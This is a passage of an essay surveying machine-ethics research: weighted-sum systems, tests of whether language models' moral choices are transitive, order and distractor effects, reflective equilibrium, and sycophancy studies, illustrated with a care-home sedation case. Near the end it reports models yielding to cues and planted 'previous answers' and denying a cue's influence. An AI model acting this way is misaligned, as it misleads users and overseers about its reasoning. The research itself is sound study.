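Engineers have tried several alternatives to a weighted sum. MedEthEx, an early system that Anderson, Anderson and Armen presented in 2006, addressed whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind, a problem close to Mr Johnson's. It scored each option by how far it satisfied or violated the duties to respect autonomy, avoid harm and do good. It learned a rule instead of weights from cases that ethicists had judged. The rule was roughly that the worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or forgo a major benefit. Yaacov includes MedEthEx among the systems that apply only one moral perspective to each decision. That seems unfair, since the rule refers to all three duties. Its real limitation was that it covered only one kind of decision,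 which its designers had already described in terms of those duties.

Language models allow a system to start from ordinary descriptions. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) trained five copies of OpenAssistant, a 12-billion-parameter model, to favour care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity respectively. When a user asks a question, each copy answers, and another model merges the five answers. The user supplies the weights, as a profile of how strongly she holds each value, although Yaacov describes the system as learning them. The system learns how to merge the answers given that profile. It learns this by imitating about 91,000 reference answers, and nothing ensures that doubling the weight on care will double its influence on the merged answer.

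The merged answers resembled the reference answers more closely than those of the other systems tested, including Llama 2 13B. Dognin and colleagues take this as better alignment with human values, but they measured the resemblance with ROUGE, which counts overlapping words. "Calm him down and do sedate him" and "calm him down and do not sedate him" overlap almost completely. *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) combines five moral agents in a more elaborate way, using trained classifiers to score pairs of statements from their answers, but it still measures success by the similarity of texts.

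Scoring options directly avoids this difficulty. In a system that Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan proposed in 2025, as Yaacov describes it, a language model scores every available action from five moral perspectives and briefly explains each score. The system combines the scores and selects the action that best completes its task with the most agreement, or least conflict, among the perspectives. Yaacov objects that the scores affect how the system pursues its task but not whether it does so. If every site for launching a weather balloon would destroy a village's only source of clean water, the system would look for the least bad site, when it should consider not launching the balloon.

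A distribution over moral theories measures something different from normative weights, though it may look like a set of them. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, May 2026) represented each of 450 cases by three numbers that add up to 1, for consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology. DeepSeek V3 supplied these numbers and wrote some of the cases where the researchers could not find enough real ones. A classifier then used the numbers, together with the text and other features of each case, to predict which of 15 more specific theories the case belonged to. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 85.6% without the three numbers. All the reported accuracies are multiples of one ninetieth, which suggests a test set of 90 cases, so the improvement may amount to three cases.

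If Mr Johnson's case came out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, consequentialist language would fit the description best, but this would not mean that preventing harm outweighs his refusal. The researchers acknowledge that their system does not resolve conflicts. They also treat low confidence in the classifier as a sign of moral ambiguity, which again confuses doubt with importance, but a classifier may hesitate between Stoic and Confucian virtue ethics in a case where both theories recommend the same act. The confidence also depends partly on the researchers' choices, because they rescaled the classifier's outputs, which cut the average spread of its predictions by well over half.

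Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, replace numerical weights with a learned ranking of Horty's default rules, which Clara's promise illustrated earlier. In their example, a robot is delivering a package over a narrow bridge. It has one rule to wait if somebody is on the bridge, because crossing would push them into the water, and another to rescue anybody who is drowning. If someone on the bridge blocks its way to a drowning person, the rules conflict, and a robot with no ranking picks one at random. If it waits, a "moral judge", who may be a human observer, tells it that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The robot adds the rescue rule if it did not already have it and ranks it above the waiting rule.

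This feedback includes a reason, so the robot does not have to guess which feature of the situation made waiting wrong, and a single correction is enough. But the rules ignore amounts, so rescue ranks above waiting whether one person is on the bridge or six. The robot also cannot yet handle a judge whose corrections contradict each other, a problem that Baum and colleagues leave for later work.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a prototype robot for simulated bridges that learned rules from case-by-case feedback and acted on them. The feedback came from a program with fixed rules, so the simulations show that the robot can learn a ranking somebody has already written down, but not that it could extract one from people who disagree.

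### Whose judgements?

The bridge example depends on a ranking that many people would reject, because it requires the robot to push one person into dangerous water to reach another. A judge who also rejected it would teach the robot the opposite ranking just as easily.

Learning from many people reduces the effect of any one person's errors, but the system then needs a way to combine their views. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation, which combines values, from social aggregation, which combines different people's views. The weighted sum for Mr Johnson is moral aggregation, while combining his three carers' views on how much refusal should weigh is social aggregation and requires its own principle. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) applied a range of principles, from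 utilitarian to egalitarian, to data from the European Values Study and found that the consensus values depended on the principle used.

The same opinions can lead to different decisions, depending on the rule used to combine them. Suppose two of Mr Johnson's carers give refusal a weight of 1 and the third gives it 4, while all three give harm 3 and trust 1. A rule that minimises their total disagreement selects the median, 1, and full sedation then beats waiting by 1 to −1. Averaging gives 2, which produces a tie. A rule that minimises the largest individual disagreement selects 2.5, halfway between the extremes, and waiting wins by 0.5 to −0.5. More data about the carers' choices would not show which rule to use.

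The moral threshold would not settle this, because the judgements of all three carers would pass it. A care home could ask them to discuss the case and explain their weights before the system learns from them. The carer who said 4 may know that Mr Johnson was once sedated against his will and has feared sedation ever since. If so, hearing this would give the others a reason to change their weights, which averaging would not.

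## Whether models' choices fit stable weights

Even if Mr Johnson's carers agree on their weights, the language model that deliberates for the robot still has to apply them. Telling the model that refusal has a weight of 2 may not help much if its own judgements shift from one question to the next. Researchers can check whether a model's choices form the pattern that fixed weights would produce, since nobody can directly observe the weight it gives to refusal.

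### Why fixed weights rule out cycles

Fixed weights give each option a single total, whatever the alternative. If full sedation has a higher total than restraint, and restraint has a higher total than waiting, then full sedation has a higher total than waiting. Choices based on such totals are transitive, which means that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A has a cycle, which no set of totals can produce, because A's total would have to be higher than itself. Economists add that such a person is easy to exploit, because if she started with C, she would pay a little to swap it for B, a little more to swap B for A, and a little more to swap A for C, and would end up with C again and less money.

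A model can make transitive choices without weighing anything. For example, a system that always picked the option whose name came first in the alphabet would be perfectly transitive. Transitivity is therefore only a minimum requirement for weighing, and failing a test of it is more informative than passing one.

### Three tests for choices that vary

A model may choose A over B on one occasion and B over A on the next, so a test has to work with probabilities. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used three tests, which treat this variation differently:

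- The weak utility model requires a single ranking of the options. In every pair, the chooser must pick the higher-ranked option at least half the time.
- The high certainty model also requires a single ranking, but the chooser must follow it at least nine times in ten.
- The general random utility model allows several rankings. On each occasion the chooser draws one of them at random and follows it.

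Two invented examples show how the tests come apart.

| Choice probabilities | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B 0.6, B over C 0.6, C over A 0.6 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| A over B 0.95, B over C 0.95, A over C 0.55 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

In the first example, any single ranking contradicts the majority of choices in at least one pair, but a mixture of rankings can produce these numbers. Suppose that on ten occasions the chooser follows the ranking A-B-C three times, B-C-A three times, C-A-B twice, and A-C-B and C-B-A once each. She then picks A over B six times, B over C six times and C over A six times, even though she follows a ranking on every occasion. Similarly, a committee's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent.

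In the second example, the ranking A-B-C agrees with the majority of choices in every pair, so the choices pass the weak test, but they fail the mixture test. If 95% of the chooser's rankings put A above B and 95% put B above C, at least 90% must do both and therefore put A above C, yet the probability of choosing A over C is only 0.55.

The logistic model that a system could use to learn weights is stricter than the weak utility and random utility tests, so anything that fits it passes both. If the options' totals are fixed and the probability of choosing A over B is 0.95, as is that of choosing B over C, the model implies a probability of about 0.997 of choosing A over C.

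### Seven kinds of wrong

Wasson and colleagues took one-sentence descriptions of wrongs from an existing collection. Each wrong violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another, an ambassador jokes abroad about his compatriots' stupidity. The researchers sorted the descriptions into six blocks by how severe human raters had found the wrongs, with one description per principle in each block. They showed models every pair within a block and asked which situation was morally worse. They repeated every pair with the order reversed, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model.

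The models had to answer with only "1" or "2". The researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to each number as its first token, so they did not need to ask the same question many times. This method excluded models whose token probabilities are not available, including Claude, and required turning reasoning off. The results therefore concern immediate choices, and a system that deliberated first might choose differently. The researchers ran the five models between January and April 2026, and newer models have since appeared.

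| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility | Blocks with the same result in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
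| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

The 36 passes on the weak test are more impressive than they look, because a model that chose by coin toss would almost never pass. Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choice among seven options are transitive, and a single cycle makes a set fail. The paper lists cycles in 39 of the 2,100 groups of three options across the 60 sets, or just under 2%. Coin tosses would produce cycles in a quarter of the groups.

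Only 13 of the 60 sets passed the mixture test, which is probably less bad than it looks. All 13 also passed the weak test, so at most 13 sets could fit the logistic model exactly. But choices that follow a ranking almost perfectly can fail the mixture test. For example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 fail because the third would have to be at least 0.98. One Llama 4 set passed the high certainty test, which means the model followed a single ranking decisively, yet it failed the mixture test. The number of failures doesn't show how many were misses like these and how many were serious.

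### The order of the options

More troubling, the last column of the table shows that swapping the two situations changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of the 30 comparisons. Some changes were trivial. In the most severe block, GPT-5.2 only exchanged sanctity and authority, which were next to each other near the bottom. But in the fourth block, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven before the swap and second from last after it, and most of the other principles were reversed as well.

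Even among the four stable results, two were cycles that the model repeated both times. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each made choices that formed a cycle among a staff member who interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general who says he would never buy an American product. Only GPT-5.2 produced the same complete ranking in both orders, and it did so in two blocks.

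Order effects also make some of the passes suspect. If the pairs are A and B, B and C, and A and C, a model that ignores the content and always picks the first situation will rank A above B above C and pass all three tests. If the order within each pair is swapped, it will pass again with the opposite ranking. Grok's near reversal looks rather like this, though we can't tell from the results how much of it came from position.

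Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could also alter models' responses. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

### What averaging hides

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, as many evaluations do. On these averages, four of the five models, all but Llama 4, passed both the weak test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages even though it had failed it on every set.

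The researchers call this orderliness an artefact and say that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones. That is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, in both orders.

"Artefact" may also be too strong, because the researchers averaged over two different things. Averaging over the two orders reasonably cancels a habit of picking the first option, and may uncover a real preference. Averaging over blocks combines choices about different wrongs and can create a ranking that the model never follows. In either case, a robot deciding what to do about Mr Johnson makes one choice from options listed in one order, and that choice may differ from its average over a dozen other prompts.

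The agreement about physical care and loyalty may not reflect a ranking of principles, either. In every block, human raters found the physical care violation more severe than the loyalty violation. A model could rank killing cats as worse than an ambassador's joke because that particular act is more severe, without holding any general view about care and loyalty.

### Does holism excuse a cycle?

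If a reason's weight depends on context, it might also depend on the alternative. The philosopher Frances Kamm described a case in which the priorities among three considerations form a cycle. You may break a promise to have lunch with a friend in order to give a stranger your kidney. You may keep your kidney for the sake of your own comfort. But you may not break the lunch promise for the sake of your own comfort.

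No fixed totals can reproduce this cycle, but many people would accept all three judgements, and there is an explanation for them. The stranger has no claim on your kidney, so your comfort is enough to justify refusing, whereas your friend has a claim on you for lunch. If a system could give such an explanation, its cycle would be reasonably defensible.

The cycle involving the mayor, the bulldog and the general is harder to excuse. Kamm's example is about what someone may do, while the models had to say which of two wrongs was worse, and degrees of wrongness seem to leave less room for cycles. A holist might still find a feature that matters in one comparison and not in the others, but would have to name it, because merely saying that the context was different would excuse any pattern of choices.

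Holism can't explain the order effects, because swapping Situation 1 and Situation 2 changes neither the facts about the two wrongs nor their context. A mixture of rankings can't explain them either, because a model that drew its rankings at random would have the same probability of choosing the insult over the interruption in both orders. The numbering in this experiment also didn't indicate a recommendation, unlike order in ordinary conversation, which can carry information. For example, a nurse who mentions waiting first may be recommending it.

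Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that order effects also influence people's moral judgements, and they leave open whether models are more susceptible. Models have one practical advantage, since a designer can ask a model the same question in both orders without it remembering its first answer. If the answers differ, the system could treat the options as too close to decide between and ask a carer.

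### Coherent preferences over 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a much more confident conclusion in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models, including GPT-4o, pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which the models would prefer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

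The researchers then fitted a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the model values it. They allowed each outcome x a mean value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which represents how much its value fluctuates. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability between 0 and 1. This works much like the logistic model. The fitted values predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models, and the researchers concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

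The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, in large part because Wasson and colleagues counted sets of options that contained a cycle, while the other study counted groups of three. A set of seven options contains 35 groups of three. If each group had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 30% of sets would contain at least one. Wasson and colleagues found cycles in 40% of their sets.

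They also handle order differently. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. A model that always picked the first option would therefore appear indifferent, with a probability of 0.5, and the pooled data would hide the order effect. Pooling is a sensible way to measure what the model prefers apart from position, but pooled answers are little help in predicting whether any single answer will follow that preference.

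The fitted values also did not fully predict models' answers to open questions. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-valued option only a little over 60% of the time. Values can be coherent and still be bad, as with those fitted to GPT-4o, which implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### Ladders of better and worse

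Fixed weights also imply that if a consideration counts in favour of an option, and the option satisfies it more fully with all else unchanged, the option's total must rise. The option should then do at least as well as before against any given rival. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*, using statements from *Utility Engineering*.

They used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn each statement into a ladder of seven rungs, from least to most desirable, by varying one property. In an invented example, the ladder runs from a village clinic that can only bandage cuts to one that can perform heart surgery. GPT-5.5 checked whether the rungs were in a clear order, and 100 of 146 ladders passed. Each model then compared every rung with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, with the order swapped in half of the trials. This gave seven win rates for each ladder and fixed statement,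 where a win rate is the share of trials in which the model preferred the rung.

The headline percentage is the share of these 3,000 sequences of win rates that never fall from one rung to the next, so a higher figure means more coherence. If the clinic's win rates against the parrot were 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90, the sequence would fail because of the small dip at the fifth rung. In his essay, Lazar mistakenly describes the percentage as the share of sequences that fail.

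| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Four other configurations, run in only one mode, ranged from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 with only pretraining to 60.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the models compared two rungs of a ladder directly, they preferred the higher one in 91% to 99% of trials. A model might thus prefer the better of two clinics in a direct comparison, yet choose it over the parrot less often than it chooses the worse one over the parrot.

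Under this measure, even a small dip, such as from 0.50 to 0.48, counts as a failure, although the win rates usually followed a rising trend closely overall. But a flat sequence passes. For example, a model that preferred every clinic to the parrot in every trial would have seven win rates of 1. Those choices are reasonable, but they show little about how the model values better clinics. Claude Opus 4.6's average win rates were notably flat, and with reasoning on, only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration. It may have ranked first partly because many of its comparisons were easy.

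Coherence also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species, 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. The pattern also fits Lazar's hypothesis that a model's character is steadiest on subjects close to its post-training. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for either is weak because there were only four ladders about life and species, one about religion and three about personal freedom.

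This is the closest of these experiments to a test of whether deliberation makes choices more orderly. Five of the six models in the table improved with reasoning on, and the weakest improved most, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid lost nearly nine points. Size mattered less, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Even the best configuration failed on a fifth of its sequences. The experiment also asked for preferences about matters such as personal finances and American politics, and varied only one property at a time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* leaves open whether reasoning would stabilise a choice between Mr Johnson's safety and his dignity.

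### A bad smell before a moral choice

Irrelevant material elsewhere in the prompt can also shift a model's verdict. Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful near a pleasant smell and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues looked for similar effects in models. They collected 30 short narratives and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but irrelevant to the moral questions that followed. A narrative might describe a picnic, for example, or a foul smell.

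In the main experiment, a narrative preceded a choice between an action that followed a common moral rule and one that broke it. Some choices were easy, such as whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim. In these easy cases, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the rule-following action fell by more than 30 percentage points on average after unpleasant narratives.

That figure compares an unpleasant narrative with no narrative. Compared with neutral narratives, the largest average fall was only a little over 10 points. For Llama, pleasant and neutral narratives also lowered the probability, so much of the 30-point drop seems to come from having any extra text before the question. The other models were two small ones, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, and the much larger GPT-4.1, for which several of the effects were not statistically significant. Images had weaker effects, with average shifts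 of less than 2 points.

Instructing models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama. Turning reasoning on reduced the effect in the easy cases but did not remove it. One cause may be that models sometimes predict what somebody will do, for which a foul smell is relevant evidence, when the question is what to choose. In a case about a roommate, for example, Qwen3 speculated in its written reasoning that the earlier experience might have put the user "in a bad mood" and so influence the decision.

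### The same features with different weights

These shifts can be consistent with Lazar's finding that distractions barely change which morally relevant features a model identifies, because a model can identify the same features and weigh them differently. In the earlier example, full sedation and waiting tied when Mr Johnson's refusal had a weight of 2. If an irrelevant sentence lowers that weight to 1.9, full sedation wins with a score of 0.1 to −0.1. If it raises the weight to 2.1, waiting wins by the same margin. The model could list harm, refusal and trust each time, even though its choice changed.

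However, small changes in weight can flip only close decisions. In the same example, light sedation would still score about 2.3 and win easily. A large shift in an easy case needs a bigger cause. On the logistic model, if the probability of helping the victim fell from 95% to 65%, the gap between the two totals must have shrunk from 2.9 to 0.6. A language model that shifted this much might be weighing the victim's injuries very differently, or it might not be weighing them at all when it produces its answer.

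The two results also come from different models and different tasks. Lazar's models had to write out the relevant features, while Shaw and colleagues' models mostly had to choose immediately between two labelled options. A better experiment would test one model on the same cases with and without the foul smell, and have it list the features, say how much each one counts, and choose, all on separate occasions. If the lists and stated weights stayed the same while the choices changed, the model would be able to describe stable weights without using them to choose.

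## Revising a moral map when the case looks different

Suppose a doctor follows up the nurse's remark that Mr Johnson struggles only when a carer touches his left arm, and finds an untreated fracture. A system can then revise its map in four ways. It can add a consideration, such as his pain, change a link between a consideration and an option, or change a weight. It can also redescribe the case, so that an agitated man refusing treatment becomes an injured man protecting his arm. Redescribing a case often changes the considerations, links and weights too, and may bring in options that nobody had thought of.

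The table shows what the fracture does to part of the earlier map. Arrows mark links that change.

| Consideration | Leave alone for now | Light sedation, gentle guidance | Pain relief, then treatment that avoids the arm (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He needs the treatment | against | for | for |
| His struggling endangers people | against | for | for |
| He is in pain (new) | against | against | for |
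| He is resisting | for → no link | against → no link | no link |
| Sedation may harm him and cost him dignity | no link | against, but less | no link |
| Harsh treatment destroys trust | no link | no link → against | no link |

Light sedation was the most promising option, but now it may quieten Mr Johnson without treating his pain. Guidance that feels gentle to a carer may also hurt him. His resistance loses its links in the map because it is now mainly evidence of pain, and counting both the resistance and the pain would count one fact twice. If he still pulls away once the painkiller has worked, the links should be restored.

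Changing only the weights would make matters worse. If his struggling is a reaction to pain and not a refusal, one might cut the weight of refusal in the earlier weighted sum from 2 to 0. The score for full sedation then rises from 0 to 2, and the score for light sedation from 2.3 to 2.9. This strengthens the case for sedating him, even though the nurse has just found the best reason not to. Pain relief can't be chosen under any weights, because it was not among the options.

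### Do learned weights lapse?

Yaacov argues that once our understanding of a case shifts, the weights we first assigned no longer apply. A system that keeps using them fails because it "misunderstood what it was scoring in the first place", even if its scores were right for its original interpretation of the case. He cites research on moral case deliberation in healthcare, where structured discussion has brought out considerations that staff had not noticed.

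This argument is good against fixed weights but weaker against weights that depend on a description of the case. A system could learn one set of weights for "elderly man, agitated, resists treatment" and another for the same description plus "only when someone touches his left arm". Adding the nurse's sentence would then change the weights automatically. Yaacov's design needs something like this too, because it still has to weigh the reasons after redrawing the map, and it can get the new weights only from what it learned earlier.

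Richer descriptions make matching cases harder to find, though. Ten yes-or-no facts about a resident give 1,024 possible descriptions, and twenty give more than a million, so a care home's records will contain few cases like Mr Johnson's or none. The system has to generalise from similar cases, and the most similar ones on file probably concern agitated residents without fractures. The description also has to include the arm, and a system that only scores the descriptions it receives will never check whether Mr Johnson objects to being touched elsewhere. Deliberation is therefore mainly useful for checking such facts and searching for new options.

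### Reflective equilibrium

The fracture might also lead the staff to reconsider a principle. Suppose they have always held that they should sedate any resident who endangers people, but they now judge that sedating Mr Johnson would be wrong. They can give up the judgement, give up the principle, or amend one to fit the other.

John Rawls called the end point of such adjustments reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone's principles and judgements about cases fit together. Either can be revised to reach it. Rawls wrote that people hold considered judgements "at all levels of generality", not only about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes judgements from principles by role rather than by generality. Judgements express a person's moral outlook, while principles are candidate representations of it.

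Critics have complained that the method is too vague to rule anything out. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered with a formal model that a computer can run. It starts from a fixed pool of sentences about a topic and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments C are the sentences she accepts. Her theory T is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The model scores the pair on three qualities:

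- Account is how closely what the theory implies matches her commitments.
- Systematicity is how much the theory implies, given how few principles it has.
- Faithfulness is how far her commitments preserve the ones she started with, C₀.

The overall score is

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A × account(C, T) + α_S × systematicity(T) + α_F × faithfulness(C | C₀),

where the three weights are not negative and add up to 1. The person first picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and goes on alternating until neither changes. The score never falls and the number of possible states is finite, so the process always ends.

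One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples has seven sentences. The wording below is invented for the care home, but the logical relations are theirs.

- s₁: If staff can find the cause of a resident's distress, they should treat it and not sedate.
- s₂: Staff should sedate any resident who endangers people.
- s₃: A resident crying quietly with earache should have the ear treated.
- s₄: Mr Johnson should have his arm treated and no sedative.
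- s₅: Staff should do something about Mr Johnson's struggling.
- s₆: A resident who hits out because of toothache should have a sedative.
- s₇: A resident who is violent for no discoverable reason should have a sedative.

The principle s₁ implies s₃, s₄, s₅ and the denial of s₆. The principle s₂ implies s₅, s₆, s₇ and the denial of s₄. A carer who starts with s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅ contradicts herself, because s₂ rules out s₄. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, she replaces s₂ with s₁ as her only principle, because s₁ implies her other three starting commitments. She also forms a view about the resident with toothache, whom she had not considered.

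The result is less welcome when a second carer starts from s₃, s₄, s₅, s₇ and the denial of s₆, which are all consistent with s₁. She also ends with s₁ alone, and gives up s₇, her judgement about unexplained violence, because that tidy theory doesn't cover it. Nothing contradicted the judgement, and a particularist like Dancy would see no reason for her to give it up. More weight on faithfulness would make the method more conservative, but Beisbart and colleagues leave open how to set the weights.

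They also ran the process from 500 random starting points on these seven sentences, and 95% of the runs ended at the highest score available from their starting point. This doesn't show whether two people with different starting points will agree. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled a whole community and found it surprisingly hard to get its members to converge, even when each was sure to reach an equilibrium.

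### Could a language model do it?

To carry out this procedure, a language model would need to record its commitments, work out what they imply, and remember where it began so that it could tell how far it had moved. Its commitments would have to be fairly stable, but swapping two options is often enough to change a model's answer. It would also need to be able to add new sentences. The formal model can't do this because every relevant sentence is in the pool from the start, so nobody can discover a fracture. A language model can write new sentences, which makes it better suited to redescribing a case, but it then has to judge which arguments are valid, whereas the formal model is given them.

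There have been few attempts so far. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) proposed designing training methods around reflective equilibrium between explicit principles and patterns learned from human feedback. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares the whole training process to reflective equilibrium, treating the raw text as initial judgements and human feedback as considered ones. On this account, developers do much of the revising, and they finish before any nurse has commented on a case. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) goes further by running coherence-increasing algorithms on language models, and it reports gains in accuracy and truthfulness. But measuring accuracy requires a right answer, and a dispute about sedation may not have one.

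### When should a verdict move?

A revision is warranted if it responds to a new reason. The verdict on Mr Johnson should change when the nurse mentions his arm, but not when she repeats herself, says she will be disappointed, or praises the robot's wisdom. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user instead of keeping to a judgement it has grounds for. A test of warranted revision has to check both that the model revises its verdict when given a new reason and that it keeps its verdict otherwise, because a model that never revised its verdicts would show no sycophancy.

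Reasons are not always easy to distinguish from pressure. If three nurses all think Mr Johnson is in pain, their number is evidence when they examined him separately, but it adds very little when two of them are repeating what the third said.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, February 2026) tested how pressure affects models' moral choices. The researchers asked models which of two groups to save from death, for instance five young people or six old ones. They then added a short cue in favour of one group, or the same cue in favour of the other. The cues included survey results, the user's own preference, and a statement of what a "helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would choose. The researchers tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, with and without reasoning. They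 also adapted the existing benchmarks DailyDilemmas and BBQ, which covers social stereotypes.

The cues shifted choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points on the rescue task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Repeating the question without a cue shifted them by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek without reasoning chose one answer 47% of the time with no cue, and 2% or 95% of the time depending on the direction of a one-sentence cue.

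Pushing a model in both directions also reveals a bias that a neutral question would miss. Among the rescue conditions where a model had shown no detectable preference, 44.4% had a significant asymmetry, meaning the model was easier to push in one direction than the other.

On the rescue task, 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue, rising to 75% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Written reasoning from other configurations suggests that models often treated the cue as possible discrimination and shifted their choices the other way. That may be admirable in spirit, but it isn't warranted revision, because if a user's preference for saving the young should carry no weight, it also gives no reason to favor the old.

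Blandfort and colleagues afterwards asked models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of the backfire trials they sampled, the model identified the cue and denied that it had made any difference. Some of these denials may be true. If a cue raises the rate of some choice from 40% to 60%, up to two thirds of those choices could have happened without it.

On the rescue task, reasoning cut the effect of emotional appeals, role-play and the user's stated preference by an average of 65%, though on BBQ those effects fell by only 5 to 26%. But reasoning more than tripled the effect of giving the model three worked examples in which the smaller group was saved. Models that reasoned tended to treat the examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task. The examples contain no moral reason to prefer either group, although someone guessing what an examiner wants might sensibly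 follow them. A care robot that reasons might therefore resist a relative's pleas but still copy three bad decisions from the ward's records.

### Arguments, sources and majorities

Cues of this kind contain almost no argument. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, July 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5, arguments about 78 moral dilemmas. Each model first rated its preference on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer A) to 7 (strongly prefer B), then read an argument for a different position on the scale.

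Models moved 30 to 50% of the way towards positions one or two steps from their own, but only 7 to 24% of the way towards positions four or more steps away. To check whether the arguments for distant positions were worse, another model rated all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity. Controlling for these ratings, along with length and tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3 to 19%. Wang and Koch conclude that distance affects how far models move when the strength of the reasons should decide it. That criticism may be slightly too harsh, because one ordinary argument seldom justifies going from one end of a scale to the other, and moving only part of the way may be sensible. The researchers also didn't deliberately compare weak arguments with strong ones, so they cannot say how much further a better argument would have moved the models.

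The influence of a position's supposed source is harder to defend. The researchers told models that a position the models had not favoured was their own previous answer, the user's, or another AI's. GPT-4o adopted it in 91%, 44% and 17% of cases respectively. Newer models were much less suggestible, and GPT-5.4 adopted the position only 12% of the time when told it was its own earlier answer. When a model had adopted a planted position, the researchers gave it an argument for its original view. Seven of the eight models still favoured the planted position in 26 to 47% of cases, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%. If a system keeps a moral map, anyone who can insert a false entry into its record may get it to defend the entry as its own.

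In a third experiment, seven of the models each debated with three copies of themselves, which argued for positions the researchers had assigned. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 lost confidence steadily as more copies opposed them. The other five held firm against two opponents out of three, and some gave way only when all three disagreed. GPT-4o was more confident with one ally than with three. That difference is hard to justify, although people in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments also resisted a majority better when they had an ally.

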